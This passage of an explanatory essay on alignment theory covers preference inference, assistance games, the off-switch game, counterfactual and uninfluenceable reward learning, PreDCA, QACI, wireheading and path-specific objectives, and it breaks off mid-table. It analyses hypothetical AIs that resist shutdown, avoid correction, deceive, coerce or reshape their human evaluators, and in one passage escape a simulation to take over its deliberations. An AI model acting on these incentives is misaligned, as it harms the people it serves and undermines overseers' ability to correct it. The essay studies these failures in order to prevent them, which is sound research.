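Scientists usually choose the simplest of the theories that fit equally well, but that rule doesn't help here and probably favours the absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. The last two explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour itself, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because it differs by two minus signs. The sensible one has to include her biases in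 detail, for instance why an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for chocolate more than the price they will pay for wine.

The proofs hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex, and they support this with qualitative arguments. For example, people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and a person's judgement of her own values can change with the order of the questions.

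However, people do work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, that they didn't get from observation alone. Noisy rationality is such an assumption. It gives the AI in an assistance game a way to choose between explanations of a person's behaviour, but if she keeps making the same mistake, the AI can take it for a preference. Her behaviour can show that the assumption predicts badly, but not whether the designer should revise what the AI assumes about her wants or about her errors.

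*The Pointers Problem* adds that even a perfectly rational person's preferences would be hard to infer, because her choices in the situations she actually faces reveal little about what she would prefer in other situations.

### Ends and means

A rational person can also mislead an AI by planning ahead. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, in which case the assistant should cook them more often. Or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for healthier ice cream. In the second case, an AI that took vegetables as her goal would be mistaking a means to health for something she wants in itself.

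Standard reward learning tends to confuse a person's reward with her estimate of future value. People compare two short clips of behaviour, and the algorithm assumes that they prefer the one with more reward in it. But people also consider how promising the situation is when a clip ends. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip is a single step from the same starting point, and the algorithm has unlimited data, the learned reward equals the person's estimate of future value plus a constant, and her actual reward drops out. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and estimated future value.

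Mistakenly giving even a little reward to a means can be disastrous. In their example, an everyday state is worth 0 to the person, a means to her goal is worth −1, and the goal itself is worth a large amount, say 100, after which everything returns to the everyday state. If it takes an average of 100 steps to leave the everyday state, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. If the learned reward mistakenly credits the means with 5, staying in that state earns 5 per step, while the full cycle earns about 1.03. The AI therefore stays in the means state, and the person loses 1 at every step, which is the worst result possible in this world.

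Their theorem covers only this small world, and they expect their strict definition of the mistake to fit few real cases. But they identify two warning signs: a highly valued state that the AI can rarely reach, and a state that appears to offer a high reward, gives a low one and is easy to stay in. Something similar happened in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent with a learned reward had to climb a ladder to get a key, but climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

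An assistance game can use a better model, in which the human plans ahead. The likelihood can then account for Alice choosing vegetables for her health, and the AI can ask her why she chose them. But the designer still has to get the model right, and Marklund and colleagues think it may be too difficult to separate ends from means perfectly.

### A house with a hidden plan

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for toy problems with fewer than twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house together in a version of the block-building game Minecraft, but only the human sees the plan. The players share a payoff of 1 for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and lose 1 for each mistake.

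A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because early attempts to help were usually wrong. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next, and a separate search procedure uses these predictions to choose an action. With a simulated human, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the number of actions the human took from 245 to 179.

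Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight models of the human, which tests the likelihood problem. Models that maximised reward built about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while people built 25 per cent. These models also predicted people's moves badly. Models that imitated recorded play predicted moves well but built too slowly. A mixture of imitation and planning came close to people in both its moves and its building speed, and needed only 18 recorded sessions with five people.

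This is encouraging, but it doesn't refute the claim that designers can't learn the likelihood from data. The researchers had given those five people their plans, and so knew what each person wanted at each move. Nobody has that information about Θ_* when a person is choosing her dinner.

In a study with real players, each participant built the same house several times under different conditions. On average, they rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. Players were impressed that it learned from corrections, since it would remove similar blocks after someone removed one wrong block.

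The assistant could not deceive the player or reach the program that kept score, so the study shows that an AI can infer a complicated goal and act on it, but not what the AI would do if it could do either. In one variant, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, so it and the human no longer shared a payoff. Laidlaw and colleagues note that such an assistant might have an incentive to stop the human from building so that it could do the work itself.

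They suggest extending the method to chatbots, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the assistant has completed the hidden task. Deceiving the simulated user would then bring the assistant no reward. But the assistant's reward would be the judge's verdict, and the judge could be mistaken too.

### Too little certainty and too much

An AI that values information may go too far to get it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user about her preferences, and their result about feedback doesn't rule this out. An assistance game offers some protection because the AI shares the person's payoff, which includes her dislike of interrogation. But the AI has to estimate that dislike, and it may be as unsure of it as of everything else.

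As the AI becomes more certain of what she wants, it has less reason to consult her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a human decide whether to switch it off. It proves that, if the human is rational, proposing is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to the plan being good for her and some to it being bad. Suppose the plan is worth either 10 or −10 to her, and switching off is worth 0. The table shows the values the robot expects.

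| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Propose to a faultless human | Propose to a human who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

At 70 per cent confidence, the robot gains by asking even a fallible human. At 99 per cent, it gains almost nothing by asking a faultless one and loses by asking one who sometimes errs. It can be right not to defer, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly limits the requirement to accept shutdown to specified circumstances.

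Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) recounts a dispute over whether uncertainty about human wishes will keep AIs correctable. Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed assistance games, hopes it will. Yudkowsky's institute replies that the uncertainty can run out, or be about the wrong things. In the article's example, an AI sincerely tries to satisfy human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, unsure only which colour that is.

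If the AI has learned the person's wishes correctly, it does little harm by no longer asking about them. It may still have a reason to listen, because she may know facts about the world that it doesn't. So the objection matters mainly when the AI is confident and wrong, and Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs such a case. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. In a tenth of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the AI believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. The faulty AI therefore takes the risky action whatever the human tells it about θ. When θ is 1, she loses 50. This happens 5 per cent of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the 2 she can gain in the best case.

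A shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty AI expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from stopping. If the designers instead hard-code obedience to the instruction, the human can achieve an average of 0.9. But this works only while the AI can't avoid the states in which she can give the instruction, and the faulty AI has a reason to look for a way to do so.

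## The person as they would be without the machine's influence

An AI that learns a person's wishes from her feedback depends on its designer's model of how wishes produce feedback, and it cannot correct that model from anything it observes. An AI that aims at whatever she ends up wanting has a reason to change what she wants. To avoid both problems, some researchers propose a goal that refers to the person as she would have been if the AI had not influenced her.

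*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with an envelope. Suppose the designers tell an AI to maximise the reward function that somebody put in the envelope an hour ago. The AI can only find out what that function is. If they instead specify whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the AI can write its own note. They could also specify what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the AI on. The AI can still write a note, but that note is not evidence of what the person would otherwise have written.

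### Feedback that never came

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that follows this last kind of instruction. The designer chooses a safe policy, π_safe, a fixed way of behaving that should influence the user as little as possible. The agent predicts how the user would have set its reward function if it had followed π_safe, and acts to maximise that function. Formally, it maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ̃_t), where S_t is the state it actually brings about at step t and Θ̃_t is the predicted settings for that step under π_safe.

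On the grid of rocks and diamonds, the settings initially reward rocks, and the user corrects them when the agent visits her. Suppose the agent has already learned how she corrects them, and π_safe walks to her and stays there. The agent predicts that under π_safe the settings would be +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, so it scores the goal area as the user would, whatever the real settings are. It gains nothing by flipping a setting or avoiding her. It also doesn't need to visit her, because it can already predict her corrections.

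Everitt and colleagues see two advantages in this design. First, unlike an agent that ignores future changes to its settings, a counterfactual agent can plan for several possible reward functions while it is unsure which one the user would choose, which may make it more careful about side effects. Second, the designer no longer has to specify how the user's hidden wishes produce her feedback, because the agent only has to predict the feedback. It can learn to predict it from experience if the process that produces feedback is stable and works the same way in the real and the imagined history.

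That condition is demanding. In the apricot scene, the AI could learn what the observer does on days when it leaves her alone. But if it has worked beside her for a year, it has to predict what she would ask for after a year without it, and nobody will observe that year. If its causal model is wrong, it will pursue the wrong goal, with no feedback from that year to reveal the error.

Everitt and colleagues also show that, if the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based, the agent's only instrumental reason to influence the function's real settings is to make them more informative about the imagined ones. As with direct learning, this doesn't rule out harmful ways of getting information. The calculations can also require a lot of computing power.

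### Asking the parent with the easier answer

Armstrong and colleagues analyse when an agent can influence what it learns about its own goal. In their example, a child wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor and will accept the answer of whichever parent she asks. Banking is easier to succeed in, so it brings a reward of 10, compared with 1 for medicine. She knows her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor". Asking her mother reduces her reward by 1, whichever career she then pursues.

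| Action | Reward if banking is the right career | Reward if medicine is the right career | Reward by the answer she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Whichever career is right, asking the father gives 1 more reward than asking the mother. But a child who maximises the reward in the last column asks her mother, because her choice of parent determines which career counts as right. If the right career is instead the one her mother would have named, whomever the child asks, only the first column of rewards matters, so she asks her father and becomes a banker.

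An AI could steer a single person in the same way. Suppose plums are easy to get, so serving one brings a reward of 10, while serving a scarce apricot brings 1. If the AI asks the observer a neutral question, she chooses an apricot. If it first praises the plums, which lowers its reward by 1, she chooses a plum. An AI that scores itself by her final choice gets 9 if it praises the plums and 1 if it asks the neutral question. If the goal is instead the fruit she would have chosen without the praise, the AI gains nothing by praising the plums and loses 1.

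Armstrong and colleagues treat a learning process as a rule that gives the probability of each reward function R after each possible history h of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if these probabilities come entirely from facts about the environment. There must be a fixed rule η that assigns reward functions to possible environments μ, so that for every history

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h)

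The agent's actions can then affect what it learns about its environment, but not which reward function belongs to that environment. A process is unriggable if it meets a weaker condition, that the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess. If it plays white, its goal is for white to win, and if it plays black, its goal is for black to win. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the two goals without swapping the sides. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent swaps them anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

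They also prove that any unriggable process has the same expected reward functions as some uninfluenceable one, provided that the set of possible environments is large enough. The two processes lead to the same behaviour, but the uninfluenceable one can assign goals that nobody had in mind. For example, if all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, then in the world where both parents say "banker", the child's goal is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

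An unriggable learning process prevents the loss in the table. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with such a process never chooses a policy that is certain to be worse than another by every reward function it might learn. If the process is riggable, the reward functions can always be relabelled so that the agent's optimal policy is certain to be worse in this way.

### Four tests on a grid

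Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid. The father is one square west of the start, the mother two squares east, money one square north and a stethoscope one square south. An agent gets a reward of 10 for the money if it is a banker and 1 for the stethoscope if it is a doctor, and loses 0.1 for each step. The standard agent adopts the career named by the first parent it visits, and treats both careers as equally likely until then. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so its goal is the career she would name. The table gives the rewards for each agent's best policy.

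| What the agent knows | What the standard agent does | Its reward by its own count | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
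| The parents agree, on either career | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because "banker" becomes certain only when she says it. In the second, it avoids both parents because either would tell it to become a doctor, and as long as it doesn't ask, it credits itself with half the value of the money.

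These results show clearly what steering looks like, but the comparison favours the counterfactual agent. Armstrong and colleagues take the mother's answer as correct, and the counterfactual agent was built to pursue that answer. If they had chosen a default that walked west, the agent would have pursued the father's answer and done badly when judged by the mother's. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether designers can choose a good default.

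### The harmless default that gathers rocks

On the grid of rocks and diamonds, a default of doing nothing gives the agent the wrong goal. An agent that stood still would never meet the user, so she would never correct its settings. A counterfactual agent with this default would therefore predict settings that reward rocks, and would go on gathering rocks even after she had corrected its actual settings. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, the agent may ignore a real update if the user would not have made it under π_safe. The default therefore has to give her a chance to say what she wants without pressuring her.

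Even with a good default, the AI may ignore a real change of mind. Suppose it serves the observer an apricot, and she finds that she doesn't like apricots. Without the AI she would never have tasted one and would still be asking for them, so the AI keeps serving them. The rule that protects her from the sales talk also makes the AI disregard what she learned from eating the fruit. Separating the effects of sales talk from those of learning requires a view about which changes of preference are legitimate.

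Everitt and colleagues suggest letting the user replace the learning process. They would make the agent indifferent to the replacement, as they proposed for changes to the reward function, so that it has no reason to stop her. If the counterfactual predictions go wrong, she can switch to a process that always outputs the current settings. On the grid, if she had already corrected the settings, the agent would then gather diamonds. But the agent also has no reason to tell her that its predictions have gone wrong.

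Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is consistent with the suggestion. An agent might well gain by getting the user to rewrite its learning process, but the indifferent agent leaves that possibility out of its plans. The user's safety then depends on whether training produces such an agent. Armstrong and colleagues hope that further research might find processes that are almost unriggable and easier to modify.

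### Christiano's person in a box

Armstrong and colleagues also point out that an AI told to ask a parent needs definitions of "asking" and "parent", which they leave undefined. Other researchers have tried to define the person precisely enough for the definition to serve as the AI's goal. Their work belongs to indirect normativity, which the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, the utility of a possible world is how good the writer would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection.

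In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to write such a goal in mathematics. His formula identifies a person by a record of what she sees in a closed room and how she responds, and it refers to the simplest model that fits the record. The modelled person then gets a powerful imaginary computer to help her work out what the AI should value. If the record is complete before the AI starts, nothing the AI does to the real person can change what the formula refers to.

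Christiano's formula assumes that the simplest model that fits the record of a person's behaviour is a model of that person. Many programs fit any finite record, and the one the formula selects must keep behaving as she would when alone with a vast computer, a situation quite unlike the closed room where she was recorded. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity can't separate a person's wants from her errors when inferring wants from behaviour. Christiano's formula avoids this difficulty because the modelled person states the goal herself, but if she reasons badly, her mistakes become part of the goal.

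Christiano did not think this adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. Two years later he proposed approval-directed agents, which need no such definition of the person.

### The user as a cause of the AI

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, proposed a definition based on the AI's own origins, called PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance). It rests on a theory called infra-Bayesianism. In the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she explains that she and her collaborators developed the theory to analyse learning agents whose hypotheses may not include the true environment. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*,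 extended it to hypotheses that cover both the physical world and the results of computations. Roughly, their central tool, the bridge transform, determines which computations the physical universe carries out. Informally, a program is running if the world would look different had the program given a different output.

PreDCA treats a person as one of these programs. In the detection step, the AI looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented its existence by acting differently. The programmer who switched it on is a precursor, and so is a cat that could have chewed through the power cable. The classification step must then pick out the user, for example with a rough scientific model of human thinking, or by looking for the precursor in the quickest two-way causal contact with the AI. In the assistance step, the AI infers the user's utility function from her behaviour before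 the AI existed and maximises it. The goal doesn't depend on a button the AI could press, and persuading or drugging the user later doesn't change it.

To infer the utility function, Kosoy's method gives each candidate U a probability proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / p(U)

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program for U, and p(U) is the chance that a random policy would serve U at least as well as the user's does. The method therefore favours simple goals that she serves unusually well.

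The score may still favour an absurd goal. Suppose the AI has a record of 1,000 yes-or-no choices a person made, and a 300-bit program can reproduce them. The goal "make exactly these choices" takes about 300 bits to describe, and a random policy achieves it with probability 2^−1000, so its score is 2^700. If a sensible goal takes 50 bits, and one random policy in 2^500 achieves it as well as she does, its score is 2^450. The AI would conclude that she wants to do exactly what she did, which is one of the absurd explanations in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. If reproducing her choices took 600 bits, the sensible goal would score higher, at 2^450 against 2^400. Kosoy hopes for theorems showing that the AI can infer a sufficiently intelligent agent's utility function almost without ambiguity.

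The AI may also pick the wrong user. Because it prefers simple hypotheses, it might conclude that it lives in a simulation run by some other civilisation, if that is simpler to describe than the real world. It would then treat whoever runs the simulation as its creator and serve them. PreDCA is meant to discard any hypothesis in which a precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI.

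Soto (2022), in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, doubts that this filter would be good enough. A model of human thinking would have to be very precise to exclude every simulator that resembles a human. The AI also has to search an enormous space of hypotheses to find the true one, and it may come across the dangerous ones along the way. Soto thinks the hardest part of the problem may remain, in the form of pruning this search.

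He also objects to the test for which programs are running. Suppose one program tries to prove a formal system consistent and another tries to derive a contradiction from it. They can't both succeed, so their outputs are logically linked. Even if only one is running, changing the other's output would also change the imagined world, so the test counts both as running. Soto reports that Kosoy accepts this, and that the test actually finds the programs whose outputs the universe has information about. He thinks repairing the test would take a theoretical breakthrough, which he considers unlikely.

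Soto worries more broadly that the AI would fix the future according to the messy habits and biases of one person or group. The user probably wants later generations to make their own decisions, so the result need not be narrow, but Soto expects her quirks to affect it. Kosoy acknowledges a related weakness, which is that once the AI is confident it has identified the user correctly, it will defer to her only as far as the inferred goal requires.

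Kosoy has continued to work on a wider programme, the learning-theoretic agenda. In Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, she explains its aims and why more theory is needed. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, her page of short notes, links to a February 2025 post gauging interest in a mentorship programme on the agenda and a January 2026 call for applications to her mentorship at PIBBSS, a research organisation.

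### A question, an answer and the time between

Tamsin Leake's proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), doesn't require defining an agent or a human. Before the AI starts, a person receives a large, distinctive data file called the question, and some time later she produces another called the answer. The formula refers to whatever turned the question into the answer, which should be the person at work during that interval. The AI then has to work out what she would have answered if the question had been different.

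The person could be asked which utility function an AI should maximise. If she needs more time, she could answer with a new question for another imagined run of the same interval, so a short stretch of real time could stand for a very long period of thought. The interval is already over, so the AI can't alter it. The AI can only estimate her answers, by rough guesswork or detailed simulation, and it benefits from estimating them accurately.

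For this to work, the formula has to find the two files inside a complete description of a world. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* proposes a "carver" function, which splits a world into a piece of data and everything else, and provides a way to replace that piece with different data. In most other worlds, the carver would return garbage. The hope, which the paper does not prove, is that the correct ways of carving work often enough to outweigh the noise.

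Leake and Persson, working at the research group Orthogonal, give a fuller mathematical version in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* and believe it fills in most of the critical details. Leake's index of the work, *the QACI alignment plan table of contents*, lists locating the data as a separate topic, the "blob location problem". The same files might also exist in a backup, or in a simulation that somebody else controls. If the formula picked out one of those copies, the process between question and answer might not involve the person at all.

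Even if the formula finds the right person, her answer comes from a time before the AI existed, so it can't reflect what she learns afterwards unless she tells the AI to follow what she or other people later decide. But those people will live in a world that the AI has helped to shape, so the AI could again gain by influencing their decisions.

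## The human evaluator as a link that can be tampered with

An AI can't influence an answer that a person gave before the AI existed, but it can influence the person who uses it. What it tells her can change what she believes and wants, and therefore whether she presses the button. If designers make her state the AI's target instead of the button, they may remove its reason to tamper, or they may give it a reason to tamper with her.

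### The easy and the hard problem of wireheading

Wireheading is a loose term for an agent taking control of its own reward, as the rats with electrodes in their brains did. In *The Pointers Problem*, Demski distinguishes an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one. In the easy problem, the AI wants to take control of its own reward button and press it continuously. Demski thinks Dewey's observation-utility agents, which judge plans by their current utility function, solve this problem.

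The hard problem remains after that repair. Even if the AI's utility function correctly refers to what the person wants, the AI has to act before it knows exactly what that is, and its actions can change what she wants. It may therefore have an incentive to make her want something easier to provide. This would be wireheading the person, whereas in the easy problem the AI wireheads itself.

*Stable Pointers to Value II* counts assistance games among the designs that avoid the easy problem but can run into the hard one. Designers still have to define how much the person likes a plan, and the AI can usually manipulate whatever they base that definition on. The mathematics of assistance games avoids this by assuming that the person's wishes never change, which is reasonable for a short game but not for someone who lives with an AI for years.

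Everitt and colleagues use the term "feedback tampering" for interference with the way people train or update a reward function. This can mean tampering with a machine, as when an AI forges an update, or with a person, as when it talks its user into sending one.

The most direct way around the hard problem is for the AI to help the person get what she wants at the present moment. Nothing the AI does after noon can change what she wanted at noon. But at one o'clock it will serve what she wants then, so its goal changes whenever she changes her mind. Demski accepts this because the AI is only as inconsistent as she is. However, an AI that foresees at noon that its goal will follow hers has a reason to stop her from changing her mind, just as the agent on the grid avoided the user who would correct its settings.

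Designers could instead fix the goal on what she wanted when she switched the AI on. This goal is more stable, but the AI might then manipulate her later self, or stop her from shutting it down, to fulfill her earlier wishes. Demski notes that a correctly working system would do this only if her earlier self would have endorsed it. But that condition gives her little protection if she has since learned that her earlier self was wrong.

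An AI may also be able to tamper with an idealised person. Demski imagines an AI whose goal is whatever an ideal society would decide after long deliberation. That society might simulate the real world to inform itself, and the simulation would contain a copy of the AI. If the copy could break out, it could take over the deliberations and make the society's values easy to satisfy. Demski doesn't claim that designers should necessarily worry about this case, but it interests him because the same problem recurs in each of these schemes.

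### Which paths run through the person

A causal influence diagram shows which of these incentives remain under a given choice of target. In the apricot scene, the plate represents the world and the button represents the feedback. The diagram needs separate nodes for what the observer wants before and after the AI acts, because the AI's action can affect only the later wants.

```
ACTION --> plate --> beliefs --> button
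ACTION --> beliefs
ACTION --> later wants --> button
ACTION --> button
present wants --> later wants

PAYOFF <-- whichever of these the designers choose
```

The table applies the directed-path rule to five choices of payoff.

| The payoff depends on | Paths that run through the observer | What the AI could gain from |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the button goes down | Through her beliefs and through her later wants | Deceiving her, changing her taste, or pressing the button itself |
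| Whether she believes there is an apricot on the plate | Through her beliefs | Deceiving her |
| Whether the plate holds what she wants afterwards | Through her later wants | Changing her taste |
| Whether the plate holds what she wants now | None | Putting that fruit on the plate |
| Whether there is an apricot on the plate | None | Putting an apricot on the plate |

Basing the AI's payoff on her belief instead of the button removes its reason to press the button or change her taste, but not its reason to serve wax fruit. Basing the payoff on her later wants removes the reason to serve wax fruit but gives the AI a reason to change her taste. Both targets are closer to the person than the button is, but both still give the AI a reason to tamper with her. These reasons disappear only when the payoff depends on things that altering her mind can't affect.

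The last two rows also assume that the observer only watches and judges. If she can clear the plate, refuse to open the larder or switch the machine off, her beliefs and wants affect what is on the plate at the end. The diagram then needs a path from the action through her beliefs and her next move to the final state of the plate. An AI with a goal about the world, such as an apricot on the plate, gains nothing from a false verdict, but it may still have reason to influence her, for example by hiding its plans so that she doesn't interfere.

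### Kinds of influence on an evaluator

An AI could change the observer's verdict in several ways. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of how AI agents influence one another, classifies types of influence by how they affect the target's decision. Deception gives the target false information about the facts it uses to decide. Coercion changes the consequences of the target's options, by threatening penalties or imposing them. Both definitions also apply when the target is a human evaluator. The table adds three other types of influence.

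| Kind of influence | In the apricot scene | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving her | The AI serves a wax apricot | She believes something false about the plate |
| Altering her wants | It works on her for weeks until she craves plums | She wants a different fruit |
| Coercing her | It locks the door until she presses the button | Refusing to press now costs her an evening |
| Replacing her | It arranges for somebody who approves of everything to take her job | Another person's beliefs and wants control the button |
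| Informing her | It lifts a napkin that was hiding a real apricot | She believes something true about the plate |

The wax apricot and the lifted napkin follow the same path in the diagram, from the action through the plate and her beliefs to the button. The node for her beliefs can take the values "apricot" and "no apricot", but the arrows don't show which value is true. A designer could compare her belief with what is on the plate, but would need to know the values of those nodes as well as the arrows between them.

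Checking whether the observer's beliefs are true is not enough to rule out tampering. When the AI locks the door, she correctly believes that it will stay locked until she presses the button. This is coercion, and it differs from an honest warning because the AI created the bad outcome she is trying to avoid. An AI could also steer her towards plums by telling her only the facts that favour them.

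*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Covertness is how unaware a person is of the ways the system is trying to change her. It helps distinguish manipulation from persuasion, since people generally know when somebody is trying to persuade them. But a test for covertness would miss the locked door, because a threat has to be noticed to work. Covertness is also hard to measure, because people may misunderstand how a system works, and asking them whether it changed their minds may prompt them to say yes.

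Judging whether an action harms someone requires something to compare the outcome with. One definition counts an action as harmful to a person if she would have been better off without it. If designers instead compare the outcome with her initial state and treat any significant change as harmful, they ignore the fact that people change anyway, often for the better. A news service, for example, is supposed to update its readers' beliefs. Secret influence isn't always obviously harmful either. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations by relying on people's inertia, and whether this wrongs them depends on how much weight one gives to their autonomy.

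Incentives and intent can't separate manipulation from other influence either. Carroll and colleagues note that a system may have an incentive to manipulate without acting on it, and that a randomly initialised system could, with extremely low probability, manipulate somebody without any incentive. Establishing intent usually requires knowing the system's goal and its model of the world, which are hard to determine for a language model. Incentives still matter for prevention, because Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to cause a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice.

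In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six frontier language models in 13,590 scenarios and found that a model's rank for manipulation in one environment barely predicted its rank in another, with an average correlation of 0.055. The environments ranged from negotiations to agentic workflows, so this is only indirect evidence about how a model would treat the people whose ratings train it.

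### Path-specific objectives

Demski also describes a "very hard" wireheading problem, in which designers must assume that the AI will always be able to manipulate people. The best answer he has seen, which he thinks came from Armstrong, is for the AI to delete the manipulative causal paths from its model before it chooses an action. The AI can still manipulate people, but it ignores any gains from manipulation when it evaluates its actions.

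*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops a general version of this idea. It divides the state of the world into a robust part and a delicate part. A state is delicate if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, since designers may be unable to rank them from better to worse and may think it wrong to build such a ranking into a machine.

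*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a recommender system that chooses posts to get clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing people's opinions. The method has to separate these two effects. Suppose a user clicks on 60 political posts after the posts have sharpened her opinions, but would have clicked on only 40 of them if she had formed her opinions while reading apolitical posts instead. Then 20 of the clicks came from the change in her opinions, and the designers want the program to ignore those 20.

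A path-specific objective does this in three steps. The designers choose a default action, ā. They predict how the delicate state would develop if the agent took that action, and call the result Z_ā. The agent then scores each possible action a by

U(a, Z_ā)

which is the total reward it would get if the robust part of the world responded to a while the delicate part developed as under ā. Changing the delicate state can't raise this score, so the agent has no incentive to control it.

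Their first test is a small world in which an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push her into the river. An ordinary agent pushes her in and collects 10. For the path-specific agent, the person's position is delicate, and the calculation treats her as still on the path whatever the agent does. The short route therefore scores 0, and the agent takes the long one.

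In a world this simple, the designers could just penalise barging. The method is meant for states such as beliefs and preferences, where nobody can list all the wrong changes in advance.

The path-specific agent still responds to what has actually happened. Farquhar and colleagues gave it a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident and then took the short way. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 when they subtracted 11 for each push. The ordinary agent got 10, or −1 with the penalty. The path-specific agent won't deliberately push her in to clear the way, but it also has no reason to help her out.

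Their second test simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in the topics they saw. The researchers treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust because they thought a service may earn loyalty by being good but shouldn't reshape people's tastes. Over 100 runs, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy or changing loyalty.

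Path-specific objectives did not stop users' preferences from drifting. Even a recommender that chose at random changed preferences a little, because users grew fonder of whatever they saw. An accurate recommender changed them faster, though it had no incentive to do so, because it kept showing people the same topics. A path-specific objective removes the agent's incentive to influence the delicate state, here the user's preferences, but doesn't give it a reason to keep that state unchanged.

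The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions. But if the content that most interests a user would also radicalise her, an agent whose only goal is to interest her will radicalise her anyway. It is hard to prove that a state is stable, though a single counterexample can easily show that it isn't.

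Several earlier designs also depend on stability, because decoupled approval, freezing the present reward function and uninfluenceable learning all amount to choosing a default course for some delicate state, as Farquhar and colleagues show. They say nobody had previously acknowledged this dependence.

### Help that works through beliefs

Much useful help consists of changing what someone believes, as when a tutor explains an idea, a doctor gives a diagnosis or a friend looks up a train time. An objective that leaves out every effect that works through a person's beliefs also leaves out this help.

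Suppose the payoff is 1 if there is an apricot on the plate by evening, and only the observer can go to the shop to buy one. She thinks it closes at six, but the AI knows it closes at five. She goes in time if the AI tells her, and otherwise finds the shop shut. The AI loses 0.1 for the effort of telling her. The table shows how the AI would score telling her and not telling her, depending on what is held fixed.

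| What the calculation holds fixed | Score for telling her | Score for staying silent | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
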